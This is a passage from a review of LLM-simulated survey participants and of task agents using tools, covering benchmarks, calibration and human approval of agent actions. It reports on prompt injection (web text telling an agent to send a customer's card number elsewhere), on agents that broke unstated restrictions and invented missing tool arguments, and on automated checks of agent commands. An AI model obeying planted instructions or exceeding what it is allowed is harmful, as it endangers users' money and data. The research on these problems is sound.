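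The accuracy formulas differ too. The Columbia formula gives partial credit for near misses, which makes improvements look small. Under that formula, the improvement over demographic facts in Park and colleagues' personality scores would be a rise from about 0.84 to 0.88, compared with a gain of 0.002 for the Columbia twins.

The remaining difference probably comes from how well the persona matches the question, as the comparison with item means suggested. The General Social Survey asks about legal abortion in seven different circumstances, so a prompt that omits the answer to be predicted can still include answers to closely related questions. The Columbia studies asked about subjects such as luxury goods, privacy and online platforms, which are further from what the twins' records contain. Park and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Interviews, which cover a person's life in detail,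 gave better predictions of facts and behaviour than survey answers did, by 4.4 points, while survey answers were better for subjects such as gender, sexuality and confidence in institutions.

Ahn and colleagues found that digital twins captured far more about individuals on policy questions than on others, but Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for other subjects, so we can't simply say that simulations handle attitudes well and new questions poorly. A direct test would run the Columbia studies on interview-based simulations. Outside researchers can't do this with the existing interviews because Park and colleagues haven't released them publicly for privacy reasons.

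### How well models predict whole populations

Many users of simulated respondents need only the distribution of answers in a population. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of human answers into one test of how well models predict this distribution. The datasets include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes. For each question, the model receives a description of the population and predicts what share of it chose each option.

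The score compares the model's error with the error of a prediction that gives every option the same share:

$$S = 100\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's prediction and $U$ the equal shares. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. If 70% of people say yes and the model predicts 60%, the distance is 0.10. Equal shares would miss by 0.20, so the model scores 50. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people really are evenly split.)

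The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored 34.6. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than assuming that respondents split equally among the answers. Models did best on ordinary opinion surveys and worse on choices such as gambles and moral dilemmas. On questions about manipulativeness, conspiracy theories and humour, even the best models often did worse than assuming an equal split.

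All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. Larger models generally did better, and among eight models the scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. More written reasoning did not consistently help: it lowered Claude's score from 40.8 to 39.5 and raised that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0.

### Groups within a population, and other countries

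A simulation flattens a group when it makes the group's members more alike than they really are. Peng and colleagues cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who found that models asked to speak for a demographic group gave answers that were too uniform and too stereotypical. The European study of over-determined personas found the same lack of variety among simulated people who shared a profile.

Flattening can coexist with exaggerated differences between groups. Park and colleagues divided the participants in each of five experiments into two groups in six different ways, such as by sex, age or party, and compared how strongly the groups reacted. Among people, only 2 of the 30 comparisons showed a reliable difference, about as many as chance would produce. Simulations based on demographic facts showed 12, none of which appeared among the people, and their differences were typically 5.5 times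 as large. With interviews and survey answers, the differences were typically 2.1 times as large, but 11 of the 12 reliable ones were still absent from the human data. Some of these might be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect.

In SimBench, Hu and colleagues also tested how well models simulate specific groups, using the questions on which those groups disagree most. Scores fell by 9.9 points when the prompt specified a group defined by religious practice instead of the whole population, and by 5.0 for political groups, but by only 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for men and women. Age and sex are among the most common details in a persona, so a check limited to them would miss the largest drops. Hu and colleagues varied one characteristic at a time, so they did not test combinations such as young religious women.

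Peng et al. and Park et al. studied only Americans. SimBench draws on people in more than 130 countries, and only 27.9% of its data come from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Models did comparatively well on Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, so their success with opinion surveys is not limited to Americans. But an average over many countries can hide large differences between them, and the models received every question in English, even where people had originally answered in another language.

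There is less evidence about individuals elsewhere. In the study of over-determined personas, simulated Europeans matched real individuals only slightly better than the Columbia twins did. The personas, questions and models all differed, so the comparison does not show whether Europeans are easier or harder to simulate.

### What causes the distortions

The best-tested cause is instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Hu and colleagues compared 13 raw models with their tuned versions. On questions where people largely agreed, tuning raised the SimBench score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and tuning made predictions worse on the most divisive questions. A statistical analysis found two opposing effects: a gain of 6.5 points, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and a loss of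 1.7 points because their predictions are less varied.

A plausible explanation for the narrowing is that pre-training rewards a model for giving some probability to everything people write, while later training rewards it for settling on the answer that raters like best. Hu and colleagues' comparison of raw and tuned models is imperfect, because they read the raw models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but had the tuned models state percentages. Still, Park and colleagues saw an extreme form of the same narrowing. In 200 runs with no personal information, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answer every time on 83% of the survey questions.

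Missing information is another cause supported by direct evidence. Peng and colleagues trained decision trees on the full records and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted. The trees' predictions still had a correlation below 0.29 with people's answers. The twins, which had no such answers to learn from, did as well as trees trained on about 180 people. These records therefore probably limit how much a better model could improve the predictions.

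The proposed causes of ideological bias are still conjecture. Peng and colleagues suggest it could come from the training text, the preferences of human raters or hidden instructions that a company adds to the prompt, but they did not test these separately. Hu and colleagues likewise only suspect that written reasoning fails to help because it makes answers too deliberate.

Models may represent some groups better than others for at least two reasons. Peng and colleagues think the training text may contain more from educated people and moderates. But in the interview study, people with little schooling or very low incomes, whose answers were the hardest to predict, were also among those who changed their own answers most over two weeks. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how consistently people answer. Peng and colleagues did not adjust for this, so their results can't show how much of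 the gap is due to the model.

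## What simulated answers can show about people

Many researchers who simulate people care more about what would change a person's mind than about what that person thinks. For example, they want to know whether a message makes people more willing to get vaccinated. An experiment tests this by randomly dividing participants into groups, showing each group something different and comparing the average answers. The difference between the averages is the treatment effect.

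A simulation can get average answers wrong and still get the difference between two groups right. If simulated people overstate their support for a law by 10 points whether or not they have read an argument for it, the errors cancel when the groups are compared, and the simulated effect of the argument is correct. Because distorted answers don't rule out useful experiments, researchers have tested simulated treatment effects separately.

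### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known test began as a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. They gave GPT-4 the experimental texts and descriptions of invented respondents, and had it estimate how those respondents would answer. They calculated the predicted effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85.

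*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the version published in Nature, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 might have learned some of the results in training, but the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended.

Anthis and colleagues report the working paper's comparison of GPT-4 with human forecasters. After an adjustment for measurement error, the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.84 for laypeople and 0.82 for the older GPT-3.5. For two versions of GPT-3, it was 0.25 and −0.09. These figures cannot be shares of variation, as Anthis and colleagues describe them, because one is negative. Experts made forecasts for some of the studies and did about as well as GPT-4.

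In most of these experiments, participants read something and answered questions about it, which suits a language model. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions in one large experiment. The correlations there were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. Hullman and colleagues cite another project by Cui and others that simulated 156 psychology and management experiments and found a correlation of only about 0.5.

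*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, on studies whose results appeared after each model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its average squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting no effect, and 39% lower than the error from predicting the average effect in the other papers.

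Vivalt's models were given each study's registered plan and forecast its results directly, without simulating participants. The results show that current models can predict many treatment effects, but they don't show that simulated participants would reproduce those effects. The studies had unusually detailed plans, which may have made their results easier to forecast.

### Good rankings and inflated effects

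GPT-4 ranked the treatments well, but the effects it predicted were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. The correlation between predicted and real effects does not measure this kind of error. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the simulation predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.

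Effects are inflated partly because simulated people differ too little from one another. Researchers often divide an effect by the spread of the answers so they can compare studies that use different scales. The Columbia twins' answers typically had 63% of the spread of human answers. Even if such twins reproduced the raw difference between two groups exactly, the standardised effect would be about 1.6 times as large as in humans, because $1/0.63 \approx 1.6$.

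The exaggerated effects in Park and colleagues' interview study would lead researchers to recruit far too few people, and even a twofold error does serious harm. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of $d$ standard deviations. A real effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group. If a simulation predicts 0.4, the researchers will recruit only 100 per group, and their chance of detecting the real effect falls to about 29%. With so few people, an estimate has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so even a successful study would overstate the effect by more than a third.

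Stanford University (2025) nevertheless lists estimating sample sizes among the uses of simulated participants. Any correction for inflated effects has to come from similar experiments on people, because the inflation is not always twofold. In the interview study, it was nearly fivefold.

Direct forecasts may be safer for this purpose. When GPT-6 Astra's forecast was higher by 0.10, the reported effect was higher by about 0.086 on average. If the forecasts had doubled every effect, that increase would have been 0.05. Anthis and colleagues also suggest having the model predict results as an expert would, instead of answering as a participant.

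### Rebuilding twelve published studies

A more demanding test is to put simulated participants through a whole experiment and see whether they lead researchers to the same conclusions as real ones. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds 12 classic studies for this test. One is about the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices. Others involve judgement problems or games of trust and strategy.

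A language model first extracts the instructions, conditions, questions and statistical tests from each published article, and human reviewers correct its output. The model then fills in a code template that runs the experiment with as many simulated participants as there were people in the original study. Ordinary statistical software applies the original tests to their answers.

Liu and colleagues score the results in two ways. The first score measures agreement about whether an effect exists. From each set of answers they calculate the probability that the effect is real, $\pi_h$ for humans and $\pi_a$ for agents. In its basic form, the score is the probability that both sets support the same conclusion:

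$$A = \pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a)$$

If the human data make an effect practically certain and the simulated data give it a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.2. If the human data are completely ambiguous, with $\pi_h = 0.5$, the score is 0.5 whatever the agents do, so a simulation is not penalised for failing to reproduce noise. The full version of the score is also near zero when the agents show a strong effect in the opposite direction.

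The second score measures how closely the simulated effect sizes match the human ones. It multiplies their correlation by a factor that equals 1 only if both sets have the same mean and spread. A simulation that doubled every effect would have a perfect correlation but score below 1 because of the second factor.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, each with four descriptions of the participant. The best combination of model and description scored 0.53 for agreement about whether effects exist, and the average was about 0.40. These scores are poor, because the human evidence for nearly all of the effects is strong, so a perfect simulation would score close to 1. The best score for effect sizes was 0.265, while an exact human replication should score about 0.93 after allowing for chance.

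The size scores were low mainly because the correlation never exceeded 0.31. These agents therefore failed to tell large effects from small ones, which GPT-4 had done well. The two tests used very different material. Ashokkumar and colleagues mostly compared reactions to texts in surveys, while the 12 classic studies range from estimating quantities to dividing money. Success with one kind of experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model will succeed with another.

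Nine of the ten models agreed better with people about whether effects exist when the prompt included a participant's demographic details than when it gave no description. Adding a life story to those details made no significant difference overall, though it raised the agreement score by about 0.05 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by the same amount for Gemini 3 Flash.

Larger models did not reliably do better either. OpenAI's open-weight model with 20 billion parameters beat the 120-billion-parameter version in three of the four designs. But most of the ten models tested were small or inexpensive, and none was among the strongest available from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The test therefore provides little evidence about the best current models.

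Most of the models recognised these famous experiments, but this did not enable them to reproduce the results. Scores were lowest for the strategic games, the best-known studies in the set. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents give the answers they predict a participant would give, so their answers vary less than those of real participants.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Studies of simulated participants often use an approach called validate-then-simulate. Researchers show that a simulation resembles people in some experiments, then use it in others for which they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues accept this approach for exploratory work but argue that it cannot confirm a hypothesis about people. They draw on an analysis by Ludwig and others to set out two conditions that would make it safe to replace human answers with simulated ones.

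The first condition is that the model's training data contain none of the experiments the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Otherwise, its success on a few of them may reflect memory and won't carry over to the rest. Most companies do not publish their training data, so a researcher would need either an open model or experiments newer than the training data. (There is an exception if the researcher lists all the experiments of interest in advance and tests the model on a random sample of them.)

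The second condition is that the model's errors do not change the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose liberals and conservatives both donate $10 on average, and a simulation overestimates liberals' donations by $1 and underestimates conservatives' by $1. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is still correct. But a researcher comparing the two groups' generosity would find a $2 difference that does not exist.

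Labels that are mostly accurate can still produce wrong estimates. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but a regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To know that a simulation's errors are harmless for a new question, a researcher would need the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

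Social scientists routinely rely on imperfect samples. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare simulated participants to one such sample, volunteers from online labour markets. These volunteers do not represent the population, but treatment effects among them often match those in representative samples. Researchers learned this by repeatedly comparing the two kinds of sample, and Zhu and colleagues propose judging simulations the same way.

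Researchers simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o. In one, people are more willing to take risks when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. In the group versions, participants discussed their decision either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The human and simulated effects were in the same direction in five of six group comparisons.

The simulations were much less informative about who reacts most strongly. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 ways in which an effect might depend on a participant's characteristics. The human and simulated results agreed in 91 of these tests, all of them cases where neither showed a significant difference. The simulations missed all six differences that appeared among people and produced eleven that did not.

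### Calibrating a simulation with real answers

The alternative that Hullman and colleagues recommend is statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to measure and correct a simulation's errors. The researchers simulate many people, question a smaller number of real ones and also simulate each of those real participants. In its simplest form, the estimate of an average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

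where $\hat y$ is a simulated answer, $y$ a real one, $N$ the number of simulated people and $n$ the number of real participants. The first term is the simulated mean, and the second is the average human-minus-simulated error.

Suppose 62% of 10,000 simulated people support a law. Among 200 real participants, 50% support it, but the simulation had predicted 60% for them. The simulation overestimated their support by 10 points, so the calibrated estimate is 62 − 10 = 52%. To estimate a treatment effect, researchers can make the same correction in each group and take the difference.

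This removes the bias, but the correction itself can add noise if the simulation predicts individuals badly. Researchers can therefore multiply every simulated answer by a weight $\lambda$. A weight of 0 ignores the simulation, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. If simulated answers are unlimited, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_y^2 - 2\lambda r\sigma_y\sigma_{\hat y} + \lambda^2\sigma_{\hat y}^2}{n}$$

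where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated answers and $r$ is the correlation between them across people. The best weight is $\lambda = r\sigma_y/\sigma_{\hat y}$, which reduces the variance to $\sigma_y^2(1-r^2)/n$. The $n$ real participants then provide as much precision as

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

people would without the simulation. The table gives the result for 200 people. Its last column assumes that real and simulated answers have the same spread.

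| Correlation $r$ | Value of 200 people with the best weight | Value with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |

The digital twins of Peng and colleagues had an average correlation of about 0.2. Adding a million such twins to a study of 200 people would be worth about eight more participants, and giving the twins full weight would be worse than leaving them out. At a correlation of 0.7, the simulation would be worth nearly doubling the number of participants.

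Gains in practice have been small. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones in *The Mixed Subjects Design*. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Another group added simulated answers to two large surveys and gained at most 14%.

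In the foreign-policy experiments, the best weight was typically only 0.11 or 0.12. When Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the human answers for calibration, the average error was about 0.085 with the best weight, 0.086 with the human answers alone, and 0.100 with a weight of 1. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a guide to a related problem, advises against using a model to supplement human raters if the squared correlation is below 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45.

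Calibration also depends on several assumptions:

- The real participants and the simulated profiles must come from the same population, or the researchers must know how to reweight them.
- The model must not have trained on the answers used for calibration.
- The human sample must be large enough to estimate the error and the weight reliably. The guarantee holds for large samples and does not promise that any particular estimate will be close.

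The first assumption matters because real samples are often skewed. Zhu and colleagues deliberately drew human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people, then tried to correct them with simulated answers. The correction reduced the error in only 40.7% of 120,000 trials, and on average it made the error larger.

Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers with enough human answers to measure a simulation's errors may not need the simulation. Calibration makes the most sense when human answers are expensive and even a modest gain in precision is valuable, as in some health research.

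### Simulation as a pilot

Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and for generating hypotheses. A pilot is a trial run to find problems before the main study, and a simulated one can show that a question is confusing or that the software sends people to the wrong page. If it raises a false alarm, the researchers lose some time but don't publish a false claim about people.

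The safest uses do not require the simulated answers to be realistic. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), Liu, Shang and colleagues had 12 researchers rebuild published studies as programs and run them with simulated participants. The researchers thought this would help them understand a study's procedure and try out new versions of it, but stressed that the results could not replace human evidence. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman suggests using models to generate data that violate a researcher's expectations, to test whether the planned analysis would still work.

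Using simulations to choose which hypotheses to test is riskier, because most candidate interventions do little or nothing. In the project on 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose 10 of 100 interventions work and a model has both rates. Screening with that model would select about 8 of the 10 that work and 75 of the 90 that don't. About 10% of the selected interventions would work, the same share as before screening.

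Statistical significance is a particularly bad criterion here, since a researcher can simulate enough people to make almost any difference significant. Researchers would make better use of what GPT-4 did well if they ranked interventions by predicted effect and tested the top few on people. Bickley reports that GPT-4's predictions combined with human forecasts were more accurate than either alone. People can also use such predictions to cause harm, for example by picking out the social media posts most likely to discourage vaccination.

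Rankings are least reliable for small effects, which are common in social science. Hullman and colleagues cite simulations of bargaining and other social situations that correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects. The two failures were among the smaller effects.

### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

A health agency choosing between two vaccination messages may only need to know which works better, but a psychologist wants to know why. The better message might inspire more trust, be easier to understand or mention a friend's illness. A model could predict the result correctly because similar messages did well in its training data, without representing any of these causes.

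Some researchers ask simulated participants to explain their choices, hoping to find the cause. Hullman and colleagues warn that such explanations can omit parts of the prompt that affected the answer. People's explanations are often wrong too, but psychologists have had decades to study how they go wrong.

People and agents can react to different parts of the same text, as they did in the foreign-policy experiments. Participants read about a military incident and judged whether the other side had acted deliberately. In groups of equals, more deaths made people more likely to suspect hostile intent but had no significant effect on the simulated groups. In selected transcripts, the agents focused on the phrase "without further information" and agreed to wait for more facts. This may explain why the simulation failed, but it does not explain why the human groups reacted as they did.

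Accurate predictions can also be of little use for discovery. Anthis and colleagues note that the GPT-4 study did not separately report the model's accuracy on effects that human forecasters found hard to predict, which are the ones scientists would learn most from. Vivalt similarly asks whether, if models can already forecast most results in economics well, researchers might do better to study the cases where the forecasts are uncertain.

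A simulation can still suggest an explanation of people's behaviour for researchers to test. With an open model, they can look for the features of a message that most affect the model's predictions, then write new messages that differ only in those features and show them to people. Binz and colleagues similarly used Centaur's predictions to improve a simple rule for how people choose between products. The evidence for such an explanation is how well it predicts what real people do in new experiments.

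## How a task agent works with tools and people

A task agent has to change something outside itself, such as an airline's database, whereas a simulated respondent only has to produce an answer. The agent's mistakes can cost someone money, and the person it works for often has information it needs. So designers have to decide which tools the agent can use and when it should stop and involve a person.

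### One booking, step by step

Suppose the customer in the flight example now has an ordinary economy ticket, which the airline lets her change, and she wants to move her flight from Thursday to Friday morning. Flight changes are among the tasks in *TAU-bench Airline*, a public ranking of agents on the airline part of τ-bench.

The first prompt contains the policy, her request, and each tool's name, purpose and arguments (the details the model must fill in). Developers used to write a separate connection for every outside service. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer standard, the Model Context Protocol, that gives agents one common way to reach tools and data.

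To call a tool, the model outputs a line of text in a fixed format, such as

`get_reservation_details(reservation_id="K7QX2M")`

and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. Here the result shows one passenger, an economy fare, a flight on Thursday 21 May and a payment card. This text is now part of the agent's state, and every later step can depend on it. A search then returns a Friday flight at 8:10 for $38 more. The agent describes the change and the charge, the customer agrees, and the model outputs

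`update_reservation_flights(reservation_id="K7QX2M", cabin="economy", flights=["HAT208, 22 May"], payment_id="card_4417")`

The tool returns the amended booking, and the agent tells the customer that she now leaves on Friday at 8:10. The model could have written that reply without calling the tool, so τ-bench also checks the database.

Agents often make mistakes in the arguments of a tool call. The harness can check that `payment_id` is present and has the right format, but not that the customer wants to use that card. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents tended to invent missing arguments instead of asking for them.

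### Two designs for the same job

The run above follows the 2022 *ReAct* pattern, in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions, choosing each step only after reading the last result. This lets it adapt quickly, but it may commit too early. For example, if the customer also has a return flight to move, the agent might change the outbound flight first and then discover that no return flight fits.

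In the other design, the model writes a plan before it acts: find the booking, find flights in both directions, get the customer's agreement, make both changes. After acting, it compares the result with the goal and writes a reflection. Reflexion, a system that Chaduvula and colleagues describe, stores these reflections in memory so the agent can do better on its next attempt. This works well for code, which an agent can run again, but less well for a booking it has already cancelled.

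A plan can fail because the model writes it before seeing the facts. If the ticket turns out to be basic economy, the policy forbids the last step, and an agent that follows the plan rigidly will either break the rule or get stuck. Rahman and colleagues note that fixed plans suit work that must be reproducible, while exploratory work suits plans that the agent revises as results come in. Reflection can also fail, because a model that misread "Friday" when it made the booking may misread it again when it checks.

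The two designs also leave different logs. A *ReAct* log has a stated reason next to each action but may not include the overall strategy. A planning agent's log lists the intended steps, so a reader can quickly see whether the agent skipped one. But the plan may not include the agent's reason for choosing one flight over another, and the reflection is the model's own account of what went wrong, which can be mistaken. Many products combine the designs. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can present a plan for approval and then work through it in a loop.

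### Web pages and screens

Many websites offer no tools for agents, so some agents use the same pages and buttons as people. They usually receive a screenshot. Some also receive the accessibility tree, a text list of the screen's buttons, fields and labels that software provides for blind users. The model then outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates, and the harness sends back a new screenshot.

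*Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts the errors of such agents into perception, grounding and reasoning. In the flight example, an agent might mistake a sold-out flight for an available one (perception), choose the right flight but click on the row below it (grounding), or read the page correctly but pick a flight that lands too late (reasoning). Someone reading a text log that records only "clicked at 412, 305" can't tell which error occurred, so they also need the screenshots.

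Agents have become good at ordinary computer tasks. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 with a success rate of 86.0% from screenshots alone. Scores are lower on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with longer and harder tasks. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75 minutes. These scores give partial credit for unfinished work, which can hide how often agents fail to finish. On a modified version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% when only complete success counted, according to Steel.dev, which collects such results. The stricter score is more useful for tasks like changing a flight, where an agent that cancels the old booking without making the new one leaves the customer with no flight.

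Agents that type commands instead of clicking also fail many hard tasks. The best models passed about 34% of the 74 tasks in the first release of Terminal-Bench 3.0, though those results don't include GPT-6 Astra.

Web pages can also contain prompt injections, which are text planted to hijack the agent, such as an instruction to send the customer's card number elsewhere. In a test described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an outside company ran 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models that ran with an automated safety check, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's equivalent. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its check.

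### When an agent should stop and ask

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for an agent to consult its user. The request may fit several options, as when a customer asks to move a Thursday flight to Friday but has two flights on Thursday. It may be impossible, as when every Friday flight is full. Or the agent may know what to do but need approval, as when the change costs far more than expected.

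The 516 tasks built around these situations take place in simulated shopping, music and other apps, with a language model playing the user. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when given the missing information at the start. More than half of its failures therefore seem to come from not getting what it needed from the user, and the rest from the tasks themselves.

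The kind of information that is missing also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, sometimes with part of the instructions removed. Nobody answered the agents' questions. The researchers used runs in which the same agent had full instructions to estimate what answers would have achieved. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to all restrictions | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
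|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context, such as which file to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions on what is allowed | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

An agent without a goal tends to get stuck, and its user will notice. When an agent isn't told the restrictions, it finishes just as often as when it is, but every such finished run in the study broke at least one of them. The agents rarely asked what was allowed, so users should state any restriction they care about.

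How often an agent asks for clarification depends heavily on its harness. With one harness, agents asked in 26.6% of the runs with unclear or missing information, and with the other three in 8.5% to 10.7%. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that instructing a model to ask is not enough, because their models then asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They instead trained a model with two rewards. One increases with how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and the other depends on whether the request was ambiguous. *LHAW* (2026) found that the most common fault in agents' questions was packing several questions into one.

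### Setting approval points

Designers can set a fixed rule for when an agent needs approval. The airline, for example, requires the customer to confirm every change. This works because a booking involves only one or two changes. But a programming agent may run hundreds of commands, and a person who has to approve each one soon stops reading them.

Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 97% of requests to run a command but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users review commands carelessly, because most commands are harmless. In a controlled study that tested this more directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with the agent, and at one point replaced the text of an approval request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session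 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, in which a separate model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic now uses this check by default for most individual users, and returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The study favours Anthropic's own product, and testers working on somebody else's code had less reason to be careful than owners would, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 75 points. Cursor, another maker of programming tools, uses a similar check, which blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent often finds a safer route by itself, and only about 7% of conversations need an interruption.

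People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

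### Experiments with people and agents

People can make an agent's work worse by correcting it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. One group could edit the plan, another could check and correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct result.

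| Task | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check the actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Pay a credit card | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Book a TV repair | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Set an alarm | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Book a flight | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Plan a trip | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

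The differences between the averages are not statistically significant. Editing made the results significantly worse for the alarm, where the plan was already correct, but helped with the currency exchange, where the plan was faulty. Checking helped with the trip, where the agent often chose the wrong itinerary. People were poor at telling which plans needed their help. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted any given faulty plan. The success rates are out of date because the agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, but people may still have trouble spotting a plausible but faulty plan.

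Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found the same difficulty with programs. Their 36 participants each completed six tasks with a programming agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

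People who found the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Skill in the programming language helped, but experience with AI agents did not. An obvious failure in the previous task may have briefly made people more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Both samples are small, and the second comes from only six people.

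*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, except when creating content. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that an agent raised the accuracy of administrators who manage login rules by 48% on average. These results are compatible because the trial compared people with an agent to people without one, and an agent can improve a person's work even if the agent would do better alone.

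The agent's personality can also affect the quality of the work. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) paired 1,258 people with agents prompted to have different personalities, and each pair made advertisements. Extraverted people working with a conscientious agent produced the worst advertisements.

### How early errors spread

An agent that is reliable at each step can still fail often over a long run. If each step is correct with probability 0.98 and one mistake ruins the result, a run of 30 steps succeeds with probability $0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which raises this figure. But a mistake can also make later ones more likely, because its result stays in the prompt and later steps rely on it as fact. If the agent enters the wrong Friday in its first search, the flight, price and confirmation will be consistent with one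 another but all for the wrong date.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly such an error becomes hard to undo. They removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it later in the run. Their model of the process is

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,\bigl(1-C(t)\bigr)$$

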